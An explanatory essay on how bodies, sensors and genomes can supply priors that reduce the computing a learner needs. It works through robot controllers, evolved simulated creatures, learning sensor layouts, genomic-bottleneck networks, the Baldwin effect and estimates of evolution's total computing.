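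A design that needs much less computation in theory can lose that advantage on real hardware. Current chips are fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Convolution runs well on them, but many rotation-equivariant designs use smaller, more specialised operations and more memory. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged each network until it filled a 40-gigabyte chip, the unconstrained one reached 79 million weights and eSEN only 3.7 million. Better programming can recover some of the loss. eSEN first rotates its coordinates to line up with each pair of atoms, which makes most of the terms in its calculation zero. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found it easier to scale than other designs of its kind for this reason. That improvement took specialists years of work, so engineers who need a result soon may reasonably choose a plain network that wastes computation but runs well on the chips they have.

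## What a body settles in advance, and learning a body from raw signals

A prior built into a network takes computation every time the network runs, but one built into a body may take none, because physics produces the effect directly. For instance, a funnel guides flour into a jar, so the cook doesn't need to aim.

### Work that the body does

Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged walking machines that had no motors, sensors or computer. On a gentle downhill slope, their legs swing forward like pendulums and the machines keep walking. In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) use these walkers as an example of movement that needs no active control. They add that people actively control a leg only while its foot is on the ground, because the forward swing results mainly from gravity and the build of the leg.

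The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a video of a recently dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream towards a small rock. Swirls of water coming off the rock bent the trout's body so that it moved forward. A live trout still needs a brain to find such a rock and to leave it.

Sense organs can also reduce the computing a nervous system has to do. The fly *Ormia ochracea* finds crickets by their song, although its eardrums are only about half a millimetre apart. A sound from one side reaches the nearer eardrum about 1.5 millionths of a second before the other, which is too short for single nerve cells to register reliably. But a stiff bridge joins the eardrums and rocks like a see-saw, which stretches the delay between their movements to about 50 millionths of a second. The fly's nervous system still has to compare the two sides, but the difference is over 30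 times larger. To gain that much precision by averaging, the fly would need about a thousand times as many readings, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of their number.

A body can save energy without leaving its controller less to compute, and it can also do the reverse. Roller skates save energy but make balancing harder. A door spring makes a door harder to open, but nobody has to remember to close it. McGeer's walker saves both energy and computation, which makes the two easy to confuse. They are linked in animals because brains use a lot of energy. Montúfar and colleagues cite an estimate that the human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses 20 percent of its energy.

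### How small a controller can be

Montúfar and colleagues asked how small a controller can be if it only has to produce the behaviours its body allows. They describe the agent with three tables of probabilities. The first, β(w; s), gives the chance that the sensors read s when the world, including the body, is in state w. The controller is the table π(s; a), the chance of issuing command a after reading s. Finally, α(w, a; w′) is the chance that the world then moves to state w′. Learning can change only π. The chance of going from w to w′ in one step is

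$$P(w; w') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \beta(w; s)\,\pi(s; a)\,\alpha(w, a; w')$$

Many controllers can produce the same P, and they all make the body move in the same way. The *embodied behaviour dimension*, d, is the number of independent quantities needed to specify P once the body is fixed.

A robot's knee might have 16 positions, a sensor that reads the position exactly, and 16 commands, each naming a target position. A complete controller gives every command a probability at every position. The 16 probabilities at each position must add up to one, so the controller has 16 × 15 = 240 free numbers. But if the knee can move only one position per step, all commands to go higher have the same effect, and so do all commands to go lower. The behaviour then has two free numbers at each of the 14 inner positions and one at each end, so d is 30.

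In general,

$$d \le \operatorname{rank}(\beta)\cdot\operatorname{rank}(\alpha)$$

where the two ranks count the independent distinctions the sensors make and the independent effects the commands have. Coarse sensors or commands with overlapping effects lower this limit. It can be much too high, though. For the knee it is still 240, because no two commands have the same effect at every position.

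To turn d into a size, Montúfar and colleagues chose one kind of network, the *conditional restricted Boltzmann machine*. It connects k input bits to n output bits through m hidden units, which switch on and off at random with odds that depend on the weights. If the network must be able to imitate every possible controller, a sufficient size is

$$m \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{k}\,(2^{n}-1)$$

Their main theorem says that if it only has to produce every behaviour the body allows, a sufficient size is

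$$m \ge |\mathcal{S}| + d - 1$$

where |𝒮| is the number of different sensor readings that occur in the behaviours of interest, and d is calculated for those readings. The proof shows that a controller with at most |𝒮| + d non-zero entries in its table can produce any such behaviour, and that a network needs only about one hidden unit per entry. The knee has four input bits and four output bits, so the first formula gives 120 hidden units and the second gives 45.

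Montúfar and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint had a sensor and a motor, both with 16 levels, giving 48 input bits and 48 output bits. By the first formula, about 4 × 10²⁸ hidden units would be enough for every possible controller, and they also prove that at least about 8 × 10²⁶ are needed. They then considered a single gait that lifts three legs at a time. They recorded 100,000 sensor readings and kept the most common 80 percent, which contained only 63 different readings. They estimated d at 3, so 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units should be enough for this gait.

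Montúfar and colleagues trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units and used each network to walk the robot ten times. The original gait covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds, and the best networks came close to that at around 65 units. The prediction was good, but it depended on the 80 percent cut-off, which they chose by judgement before they saw the results.

But most of this reduction comes from the choice of a single gait. If the robot had to respond to all 16¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible readings of its 12 sensors, the theorem would require at least that many hidden units, however much the body restricted its movements. The program that produced the original gait was simpler still, because it repeated a fixed cycle of 50 steps and ignored the sensors. The experiment also measures only the size of a finished controller, and a small controller can still take a long time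 to train.

### Evolving bodies that learn quickly

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, measured how a body affects learning. Their simulated creatures, called unimals, have a ball for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. Each evolutionary run began with 576 different bodies. Every creature started with a randomly initialised neural network and learned by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error guided by a reward, for five million interactions with its surroundings. The program then repeatedly picked four creatures, copied the body of the most successful one with a random change to its limbs or joints, and trained the offspring, which inherited nothing its parent had learned. Each time, the program removed the oldest creature to keep the population at 576.

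Gupta and colleagues did three runs on flat ground, three on ground with hills, steps and rubble, and three on the same rough ground with a box to push to a target. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations.

Within ten generations, the average time to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth generation reached the first generation's final performance in a fifth of the time, and ended up performing twice as well. The program had selected creatures only for their performance at the end of training, so the faster learning was a by-product. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological *Baldwin effect*, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in the 1890s that skills which ancestors had to learn could gradually become inborn through ordinary natural selection.

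This is good evidence for premise 3, because all the creatures had the same learning algorithm and none inherited any training. Surya Ganguli, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) that learning within a lifetime can be "sped up just by changing your morphology".

The search for these bodies took 20 billion interactions, five million for each of 4,000 bodies. Halving the learning time saves a later learner at most 2.5 million interactions, so at least 8,000 later learners would have to use an evolved body to save as many interactions as the search used. This count leaves out the benefit of better final performance.

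Harsher environments produced bodies that were better at learning new tasks. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, including patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground did better than flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight. When the researchers cut the training to one million interactions, the differences grew.

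Gupta and colleagues also measured the energy a creature spends per unit of its mass to reach a goal. Later generations used less energy, and among the best creatures of any generation, those that used less also learned faster. Later bodies were also more stable at rest. The researchers suggest that such bodies make better use of passive physics, which leaves less for the controller to learn. This is plausible, but correlations cannot show that efficiency itself speeds up learning, since stability might improve both.

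Other experiments with evolving bodies give similar but less consistent results. In *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021), the walking speed that robots gained by learning rose steadily over 30 generations. *DARLEI* (2023), which reuses the unimal bodies, describes a lineage that improved through small changes to joint angles and limb density, then got worse with further mutations.

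### Flexible brains in structured bodies

The 2026 review *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* extends this idea from walking to perception. It argues that brains start out highly flexible and general-purpose, while bodies are stable and specialised. The retina, inner ear, skin and muscles filter raw input into patterns, and the brain acquires specialised knowledge by adapting to them. According to the review, the body generates activity before birth that sets up the initial organisation of the cortex. After birth, it generates the experiences from which the brain learns about objects, and it structures visual input so that objects are easier to perceive. The evidence comes from computer models with bodies and from newborn animals raised in controlled surroundings.

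If the review is right, many abilities that look like innate knowledge come from general learning machinery in the brain and a specialised body. An engineer could then leave much knowledge of objects out of the program and concentrate on the cameras and how they move. But the learner would still need computation to find the patterns, and it might also have to learn how its own body works. For example, a camera sends a program a list of numbers without indicating which ones come from neighbouring points.

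### A robot that does not know its own sensors

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) studied a learning program that controls a robot without any information about what its signals mean. The simulated robot moves around a 6-by-4-metre room on two treads, like a tank. It has a ring of 24 distance sensors, one of them broken, a battery gauge, and a compass with four outputs. The program is given only the facts that it receives 29 numbers, that it can send two, and that nothing changes when it sends zeros.

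The program begins by sending random commands and holding each for one second. After five minutes it has 3,000 observations. For each pair of sensors i and j, it calculates the average difference between their readings,

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_i(t) - x_j(t)|$$

where T is the number of observations. Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so their readings stay close. The program also compares how often each sensor gives each range of values, which helps it separate different kinds of sensor. It links sensors that are similar on both measures and treats any connected chain as one group. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group, and each of the other six signals was left on its own.

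The program then places the 23 sensors so that the distances between them match the average differences as closely as possible. In the same way, a person could draw a rough map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation, and the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been.

Once it has this layout, the program can detect patterns moving around the ring, and it uses this movement to learn what its motors do. For 20 minutes it tries 32 combinations of the two motor signals in random order, making 12,000 observations, and records the average flow for each combination. It then breaks these flows into basic types using *principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the main independent ways in which data vary. The program keeps each type that some command can produce with almost none of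 the others mixed in. It found one command that turned the robot and another that moved it forwards.

This took little computation as well as little data. There are 406 pairs of sensors, so comparing them over 3,000 observations takes about 1.2 million subtractions. Trying every order of the 23 working sensors would require more than 10²² checks. Pierce and Kuipers also replaced the distance sensors with a five-by-five grid of light sensors on a camera that moved over a photograph. The same method recovered the square grid, and the program found the camera's three basic movements.

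The program did start with some knowledge, because Pierce and Kuipers gave it methods from statistics and control theory that rely on the world changing smoothly. The simulated room also had no sensor noise, no other moving things and no inertia, so the robot stopped as soon as its motors did. Pierce and Kuipers warn that real sonar may not vary smoothly, because smooth surfaces can reflect the sound away from the sensor. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, later called this a "very restricted version" of the problem. The result still shows that a robot can start without a map of its sensors if it has a few general expectations about how sensors behave.

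### Counting the dimensions of space

In *Is there something out there?* (2003), David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal showed how a simulated organism could find the number of dimensions of space even if its inputs and outputs were wired up arbitrarily.

Their idea relies on changes that an agent can cancel by moving. If a cup slides to the left, the agent can recover its earlier view of the cup by moving left too, but it cannot do this if the cup breaks. The changes it can cancel are rigid movements of the surroundings as a whole relative to the agent, and a space of n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 independent movements of this kind. A plane has three (two directions of sliding and one of turning), ordinary space has six, and a four-dimensional space would have ten.

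In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues made the method more robust and tried it on a virtual rat's head surrounded by nine small lights. The head had two ears, eight whiskers, and two eyes with 80 light sensors in total. The researchers randomly mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs for the program, which controlled the head through 300 outputs mixed in a similar way.

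1. The lights stay still while the program makes small random movements of the head. The inputs change in 14 independent ways. (The head has 16 controls, but each eye's pupil and eyelids affect only the total amount of light, so they count as one.)
2. The program keeps the head still while the lights move. The inputs change in 27 independent ways, three for each light.
3. The program puts both sets of changes together and finds only 35 independent ways, not 41. So 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 of them occur in both sets.

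A rigid object can move in six independent ways in three-dimensional space. The program also found commands that produced these movements, so it could shift or turn the whole head without moving the eyes separately.

Philipona and colleagues don't report how many movements the program made. With perfect measurements, 15 small movements of the head and 28 small changes in the lights would be enough, because one extra observation in each set shows that the count has stopped rising. In practice, it is difficult to measure precisely enough. Philipona and colleagues say the earlier method needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy", so they developed a more stable way to estimate the changes.

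The experimenters also helped the program by stopping the lights for the first stage. An animal in a wood would have to work out for itself when its surroundings were still. And the method works only if the senses register every change in the surroundings while the agent is still.

Later simulations with similar methods recovered more than the number of dimensions. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a simulated robot arm with a retina at its end. The arm learned a space shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* argues that an agent can form a notion of space without assuming that space exists, because it can describe its experience compactly in terms of changes that its own movements can cancel.

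### Putting scrambled pixels back

The grid of pixels in a picture seems an obvious thing to build in. In 1992 Yann LeCun and John Denker argued that a learner with no preference among arrangements of pixels might find the right one too hard to learn, either in a lifetime or through evolution. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues tested this in their 2007 paper *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, using pictures whose pixels were in an unknown order, the same for every picture.

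Their method resembles that of Pierce and Kuipers. It measures the correlation ρ between every two pixels, that is, how closely their brightness varies together from picture to picture, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{-\log |\rho_{ij}|}$$

The formula ignores the sign of the correlation because two pixels on opposite sides of an edge may be close together yet differ strongly. Correlation indicates distance well only for near neighbours, so the method links each pixel to the four that seem closest and measures longer distances along these links. It then lays the pixels out on a flat surface.

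Le Roux and colleagues used pictures of objects on cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27 by 27 pixels. They rotated, flipped and resized the whole recovered layout to fit the true one, then measured how far the recovered positions were from the true positions.

| Number of pictures | Typical error in a pixel's position |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 pixels |
| 50 | 2.43 pixels |
| 100 | 1.68 pixels |
| 1,000 | 1.21 pixels |
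| 2,000 | 1.13 pixels |

With 100 pictures, the method recovers a rough grid, and with one or two thousand it places most pixels within about one position of where they belong. It also recovered the layout of time and pitch from 2,600 short samples of blues recordings.

There are about 10¹⁷⁷² ways to arrange 729 pixels, but specifying one takes only about 5,900 bits. Le Roux and colleagues give a similar count to explain why so few pictures are enough. They add that the data provide a separate score for each pair of pixels, not just one score for the whole arrangement. Calculating the correlations for all 265,356 pairs from 1,000 pictures takes a few hundred million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

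Le Roux and colleagues assumed that nearby pixels behave alike, and they told the program to use two dimensions. They found that two dimensions stood out in the data, so a program could probably have discovered that too. The experiment shows that one general expectation can replace a detailed map. It doesn't directly refute LeCun and Denker's argument, which was about a learner that doesn't expect nearby pixels to behave alike.

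### Why these regularities are cheap to recover

These experiments suggest that an agent can learn the layout of an eye or a ring of sensors in minutes, or from about a thousand pictures, so it may not need that knowledge from birth. The structure is easy to find because each small part of it can be detected separately in the data. Two neighbouring sensors give similar readings whether or not the program knows where the others are. In the problem of the six switches among a thousand, by contrast, someone who has found five of the switches still predicts the lamp no better than chance.

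The computation needed also depends on how the learner searches. A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent does equally well on scrambled and unscrambled pictures, so it doesn't benefit from the pixel grid, even though the grid is easy to find. A short program that measures correlations first could recover the grid and then use a convolutional network. For this kind of regularity, building in learning machinery that looks for related inputs seems better than building in the map itself.

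There can be other reasons to build in such a map. A newborn foal that spends 20 minutes moving its legs at random is easy prey, even if its brain computes very little in that time. Pierce and Kuipers note that a physical robot using their method would need something like an innate tendency to avoid obstacles, or it might damage itself while exploring. Their simulated robot could hit walls without harm.

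Learning to move well takes much more data than learning where the sensors are. The unimals needed up to five million interactions to learn to walk or push a box, while the tread-driven robot needed 15,000 observations to learn its sensor layout and basic movements. The tasks and simulators differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a body saves more computation by making movement easier to control than by identifying its sensors through its wiring.

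### Does a body narrow what its owner can do?

A body that suits one task may be useless for others. McGeer's walkers cannot climb stairs or stand still. A general intelligence has to cope with tasks that nobody foresaw, so it might do better with a body that is as unspecialized as possible and solve each problem by computing.

The theorem of Montúfar and colleagues partly answers this objection. A network of the size they give can produce every behaviour that the body allows in the situations considered, so the smaller controller adds no limits of its own. A knee that moves one position at a time would do so under a larger controller too. But the theorem applies to a given body and does not cover what a different body could have done.

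In the unimal experiments, the bodies that evolved in the most demanding environment did best on new tasks, so adapting to an environment doesn't always narrow a body's abilities. But the new tasks were all fairly close to the old ones, since they involved moving over the ground or pushing things. Bodies that evolved on rough ground with no box to push were no better than flat-ground bodies at tasks that involved moving objects. Evolving under varied demands can therefore make a body more versatile, but that versatility may not extend to demands the body never met. In *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system*, where walking was the only task, the population turned into large, oddly proportioned robots with a few long limbs.

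An agent that can learn its own body is less tied to any one design. Pierce and Kuipers gave their program a second robot, whose two motor signals directly set how fast it turned and how fast it moved forwards. The program found the same two controls, turning and advancing, as it had on the robot with treads, even though the motors worked differently. Anything it later learned in terms of those controls could therefore carry over from one robot to the other, after another 20 minutes or so of random movement.

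## What evolution built in, and how much computing it took

The robot on treads had to learn what its own motors did, but many animals can act almost from birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hunt without practice. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. In one of its examples, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dug. These mice inherit knowledge as well as the ability to learn, and all of it has to fit into their DNA.

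### How much wiring a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They come in four kinds, so each carries at most two bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (nerve cells) and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of every connection, without its strength, would need

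$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower requirement of one bit per synapse, and the genome still falls short by a factor of about 17,000.

Small animals have genomes large enough to specify how their neurons connect. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect takes about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

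The genome of an animal with a large brain has too few bits to list every connection, so it has to supply wiring rules instead. One rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. The shortage of bits therefore limits how many independent facts about the wiring the genome can contain, but not how many synapses it can arrange before birth.

A short rule can take a great deal of computing to carry out. Zador gives the example of a one-line instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. Following it takes an enormous training run. So the size of the genome is a poor guide to how much computing went into finding it, or how much a growing brain needs to carry out its instructions.

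The cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, seems to suit short rules well because it repeats the same types of cell and much the same connections from area to area. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, work out the saving for a model with ten areas, each containing ten types of cell with 100 neurons per type. A yes-or-no table for all pairs of neurons takes 10⁸ bits. A table for pairs of cell types takes 20,000 bits, and if every pair of areas follows one of four standard blueprints, 1,000 bits are enough. (The paper prints larger totals, but these are what its formulas give.)

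Granier and colleagues also used simulated evolution to search through such blueprints. The search used 32 small networks per generation and found a circuit that carries out backpropagation. They had already chosen types of neuron and connection that they knew could form this circuit, so they had done most of the design work before the search began. Still, the result shows that a very short genome can encode a circuit that learns.

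### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the limited capacity of DNA a *genomic bottleneck*, and he suspects that it helps. Rules short enough to fit through it are more likely to work in new situations, much as a strong prior reduces variance. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given humans a larger one. (Even the lungfish's genome would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.)

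Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea by using small "genomic" neural networks to generate the weights of a much larger network that does the task.

1. Every unit in the large network gets a label, a string of ten binary digits in the simplest experiment.
2. The large network trains briefly on its task.
3. A genomic network learns to take the labels of two units and output the weight between them.
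4. Its outputs replace the large network's weights, and the procedure returns to step 2.

After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues generated the large network's weights one last time and tested it without any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
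| Small photographs in ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. In the video game BeamRider, the large network played almost perfectly from the start, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

Using this prior takes very little computing. Generating all the weights for the digit task takes roughly 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOPs, about as much as learning from 300 pictures, whereas ordinary training uses about 1.2 million picture presentations. Finding the prior takes much more computing, because the 500 rounds of the search used five million presentations, over four times as many as ordinary training, and the genomic networks also had to be trained.

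The compressed networks started out more accurate but did not learn faster. On the photographs, their accuracy rose along the same curve as that of a network that had started with random weights and trained to the same accuracy. The prior therefore saved only the training needed to reach that starting accuracy, and it did not always help on other tasks. Weights generated for digits slightly slowed a network learning to classify clothes, but weights generated for photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. An uncompressed copy of the trained weights helped just as much, but it contained 92 times as many numbers.

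Compression also seemed to eliminate odd ways of moving. A simulated cheetah that learned from random weights often ended up tumbling or sliding on its back, because this earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs with compressed weights ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

This work does not show how much computing natural selection would need to find such a genome. The genomic network is trained by gradient descent directly on the trained weights of the previous round, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic.

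Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to memory. A *reservoir* is a network whose internal connections stay fixed while a simple output layer is trained on its activity. Theirs grows by repeatedly copying one module of 20 to 80 units, and a small genomic network generates the connections from each module to the next. The reservoir receives a stream of binary digits and must output whether the last two contain an odd number of ones, then also whether the last three do, and so on up to about 40.

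If the connections between modules are trained directly, the number of adjustable weights grows with the number of modules and with the square of their size. The genomic network needs orders of magnitude fewer weights, and the number hardly changes as modules are added. So few are enough because each module has nearly the same job, combining the previous module's answer with one more digit. The order of the tasks avoids the huge search that parity usually requires, much as the extra lamps helped by showing the steps of the staircase problem.

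But fewer adjustable weights don't necessarily mean less computing, because the small network must generate every connection and the error signal has to pass back through both networks. Hamidi and colleagues count weights rather than operations, and some of their genomic networks were slow to begin learning.

### How learning can guide evolution

Natural selection can't copy what an animal has learned into its genes, but learning can still affect which genes spread. This is called the Baldwin effect, and it also appeared in the evolved bodies of the unimals. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presented the first computer model of it.

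Each of 1,000 simulated organisms has 20 genes, and each gene controls one switch in its brain. A gene with the value 1 sets the switch correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a question mark leaves it for the organism to learn. The brain is useless unless all 20 switches are right, which is true of only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings.

An organism guesses the settings of its open switches at random, up to 1,000 times. If it succeeds after i guesses, its fitness, which determines its expected share of offspring, is

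$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

An organism born with every switch set correctly has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. The formula gives the averages in between.

| Open switches (all others correct) | Average guesses needed, with no limit | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.0 |

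Without learning, an organism would have a fitness of 20 if all its genes were right and 1 otherwise, so selection could not favour any organism over another until a perfect one appeared by chance. With learning, fitness rises gradually as more of the genes are right. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless.

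According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations with learning, and would be expected to stay near 1 without it. An organism with eleven correct genes and nine open switches would have a fitness of roughly 11.6, so evolution built in part of the answer and left the rest to learning. There was little selection pressure to build in the whole answer, because fixing the last five switches raises an organism's fitness by only 3 percent.

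Learning reduced the number of generations needed here, but not the amount of computing. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each allow 50 million guesses, while a program that tried every setting would need at most 1,048,576. Organisms that succeed early stop guessing, so the true total is lower, but the model is no evidence that a search aided by learning can find a prior in few operations.

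Other researchers doubt that learning even reduces the number of generations evolution needs. In the simulations of *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), evolution without learning had a fair chance of finding the answer if more than about 40 percent of genes were correct at the start. The perfect organism's genes then quickly took over the population. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) treats the general claim that learning speeds up evolution as an illusion, and reports no clear evidence that the Baldwin effect has occurred in nature.

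### Evolving networks that learn faster

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) kept inheritance and learning separate in the same way, but used neural networks. The networks had to learn facts, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. In each generation, every network trained for 100 passes through the data, and the three that then performed best became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had *before* training, with small random changes.

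After 4,000 generations, an evolved network needed 148 training passes to exceed 99 percent accuracy, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Evolution had given the networks better starting conditions for learning rather than inborn knowledge of canaries, since they still did badly before training. The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, started with a better score but learned no faster.

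The gain may not carry over to other tasks, since the networks evolved on the same small task later used to measure their learning speed. It may also come simply from larger starting weights, because networks of this kind often learn slowly when their weights start very small. The first networks had weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4,000 random changes of the size used here would by themselves spread the weights to around 0.6. A comparison with networks that received the same random changes without selection would show how much of the gain is due to selection.

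### Practice before the eyes open

Genes can also make a brain practise. Before a young mammal sees anything, bursts of activity sweep across its retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and travel on to the brain. These *retinal waves* occur before birth in monkeys, and in mice they continue after birth until the eyes open.

In 2021, neuroscientists at Yale reported that for a few days the retinal waves in newborn mice run mostly in one direction, the same direction a scene would move across the retina if the mouse were walking forwards. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, brain cells that detect motion developed less well. This is good evidence that the waves help to train vision and are not just a by-product of growth.

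It is less clear how much the waves contribute. Some neuroscientists see them as training data that evolution has tailored to the developing brain, since they progress from coarse patterns to finer ones. In computer models, waves alone can set up much of the early visual system's organisation. Sceptics reply that the waves carry very little information compared with what an adult knows, and that the brain could probably learn the same things from ordinary scenes, so the waves may save only a few days of visual experience.

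The waves give an animal useful vision sooner and reduce the number of real scenes it needs. But they don't obviously reduce computing, because the brain still has to learn from the waves. They would reduce it only if they were easier to learn from than ordinary scenes, just as easy examples of parity are easier to learn from than ordinary examples.

### Who pays for the prior

A prior saves computing overall once the number of agents that use it exceeds the computing needed to find it divided by the computing it saves each agent. If Midler and Pan Vazquez used 100 networks in each generation, as they did when testing evolution without learning, then finding their prior took 4,000 × 100 × 100, or 40 million, passes through the data. The prior saves each later network 1,597 − 148 = 1,449 passes, so about 27,600 networks must use it to save as many passes as the search took. A similar calculation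 for the unimals gave 8,000 learners.

Animals can reach such numbers easily, because a successful species has many descendants and each has to learn afresh. A squirrel's knowledge of its wood, for example, is lost when it dies. Zador compares two imaginary species with equal adult ability. One has 98 percent of that ability at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first would outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter.

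Shuvaev and colleagues put this into a formula. If c(t) is the share of decisions an animal gets right on day t, its chance p(t) of still being alive changes by

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,\big[1 - \alpha\,(1 - c(t))\big]$$

where α measures how dangerous mistakes are. With α = 0.02, a month at 50 percent kills about a quarter of the young, while a month at 98 percent kills about one in a hundred. Evolution would therefore favour inborn abilities even if learning them took no computing at all. This makes animals weaker evidence for the computing argument than they first appear, because their instincts may mainly save lives.

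Software changes the calculation because people can copy a trained network, and the copies need no training. The number of separate training runs therefore replaces the number of agents in the break-even formula. An engineer who wants 27,600 networks that know about canaries can train one from scratch in 1,597 passes and copy it, instead of running 40 million passes of evolution.

Even with copying, some knowledge has to be learned individually. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where its own fruit trees grow, and a household robot has to learn its own kitchen. If millions of robots each keep learning, there are again millions of learners. Designers also reuse some priors, such as convolution, in thousands of separate training runs. And a prior that reduces the computing needed for each action saves computing every time a copy acts, however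 that copy got its knowledge. The case for building in knowledge is weakest when the knowledge is general and a single training run can acquire it and pass it on to every copy.

### Estimates of evolution's computing

Evolution produced the prior that humans are born with. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat that process. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, mostly in insects, over a billion years. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, as in very simple models, the total is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. More detailed models would raise the total a thousandfold or more.

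Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in 2020 as part of a report on when AI might transform the world. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the average ancestor to have been about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOPs a second, and she assumes a population of 10²¹. So

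$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

She also estimated how much computing a human brain does in childhood and youth. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOPs in 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because human technology is usually less efficient than its biological counterparts. In her final forecast, she gave evolution's total a weight of 10 percent and the lifetime figure 5 percent.

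| Quantity | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime to age 30 | 10²⁴ |
| The same with Cotra's allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁷ |
| Training a model as powerful as a brain, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ |
| All nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ |

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives about 10²⁴ FLOPs for training PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. That is about 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, but evolution's total is about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more than Grok 4's.

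When a training run needs more computing than a childhood, the reason may be that today's learning methods are less efficient than the brain's, or that a child starts with so much from evolution that its own learning is only the final stage. Zador favours the second explanation and suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name as "supervised learning" for what artificial networks do. The computing totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The comparison is also loose, since a large language model reads far more than any person could.

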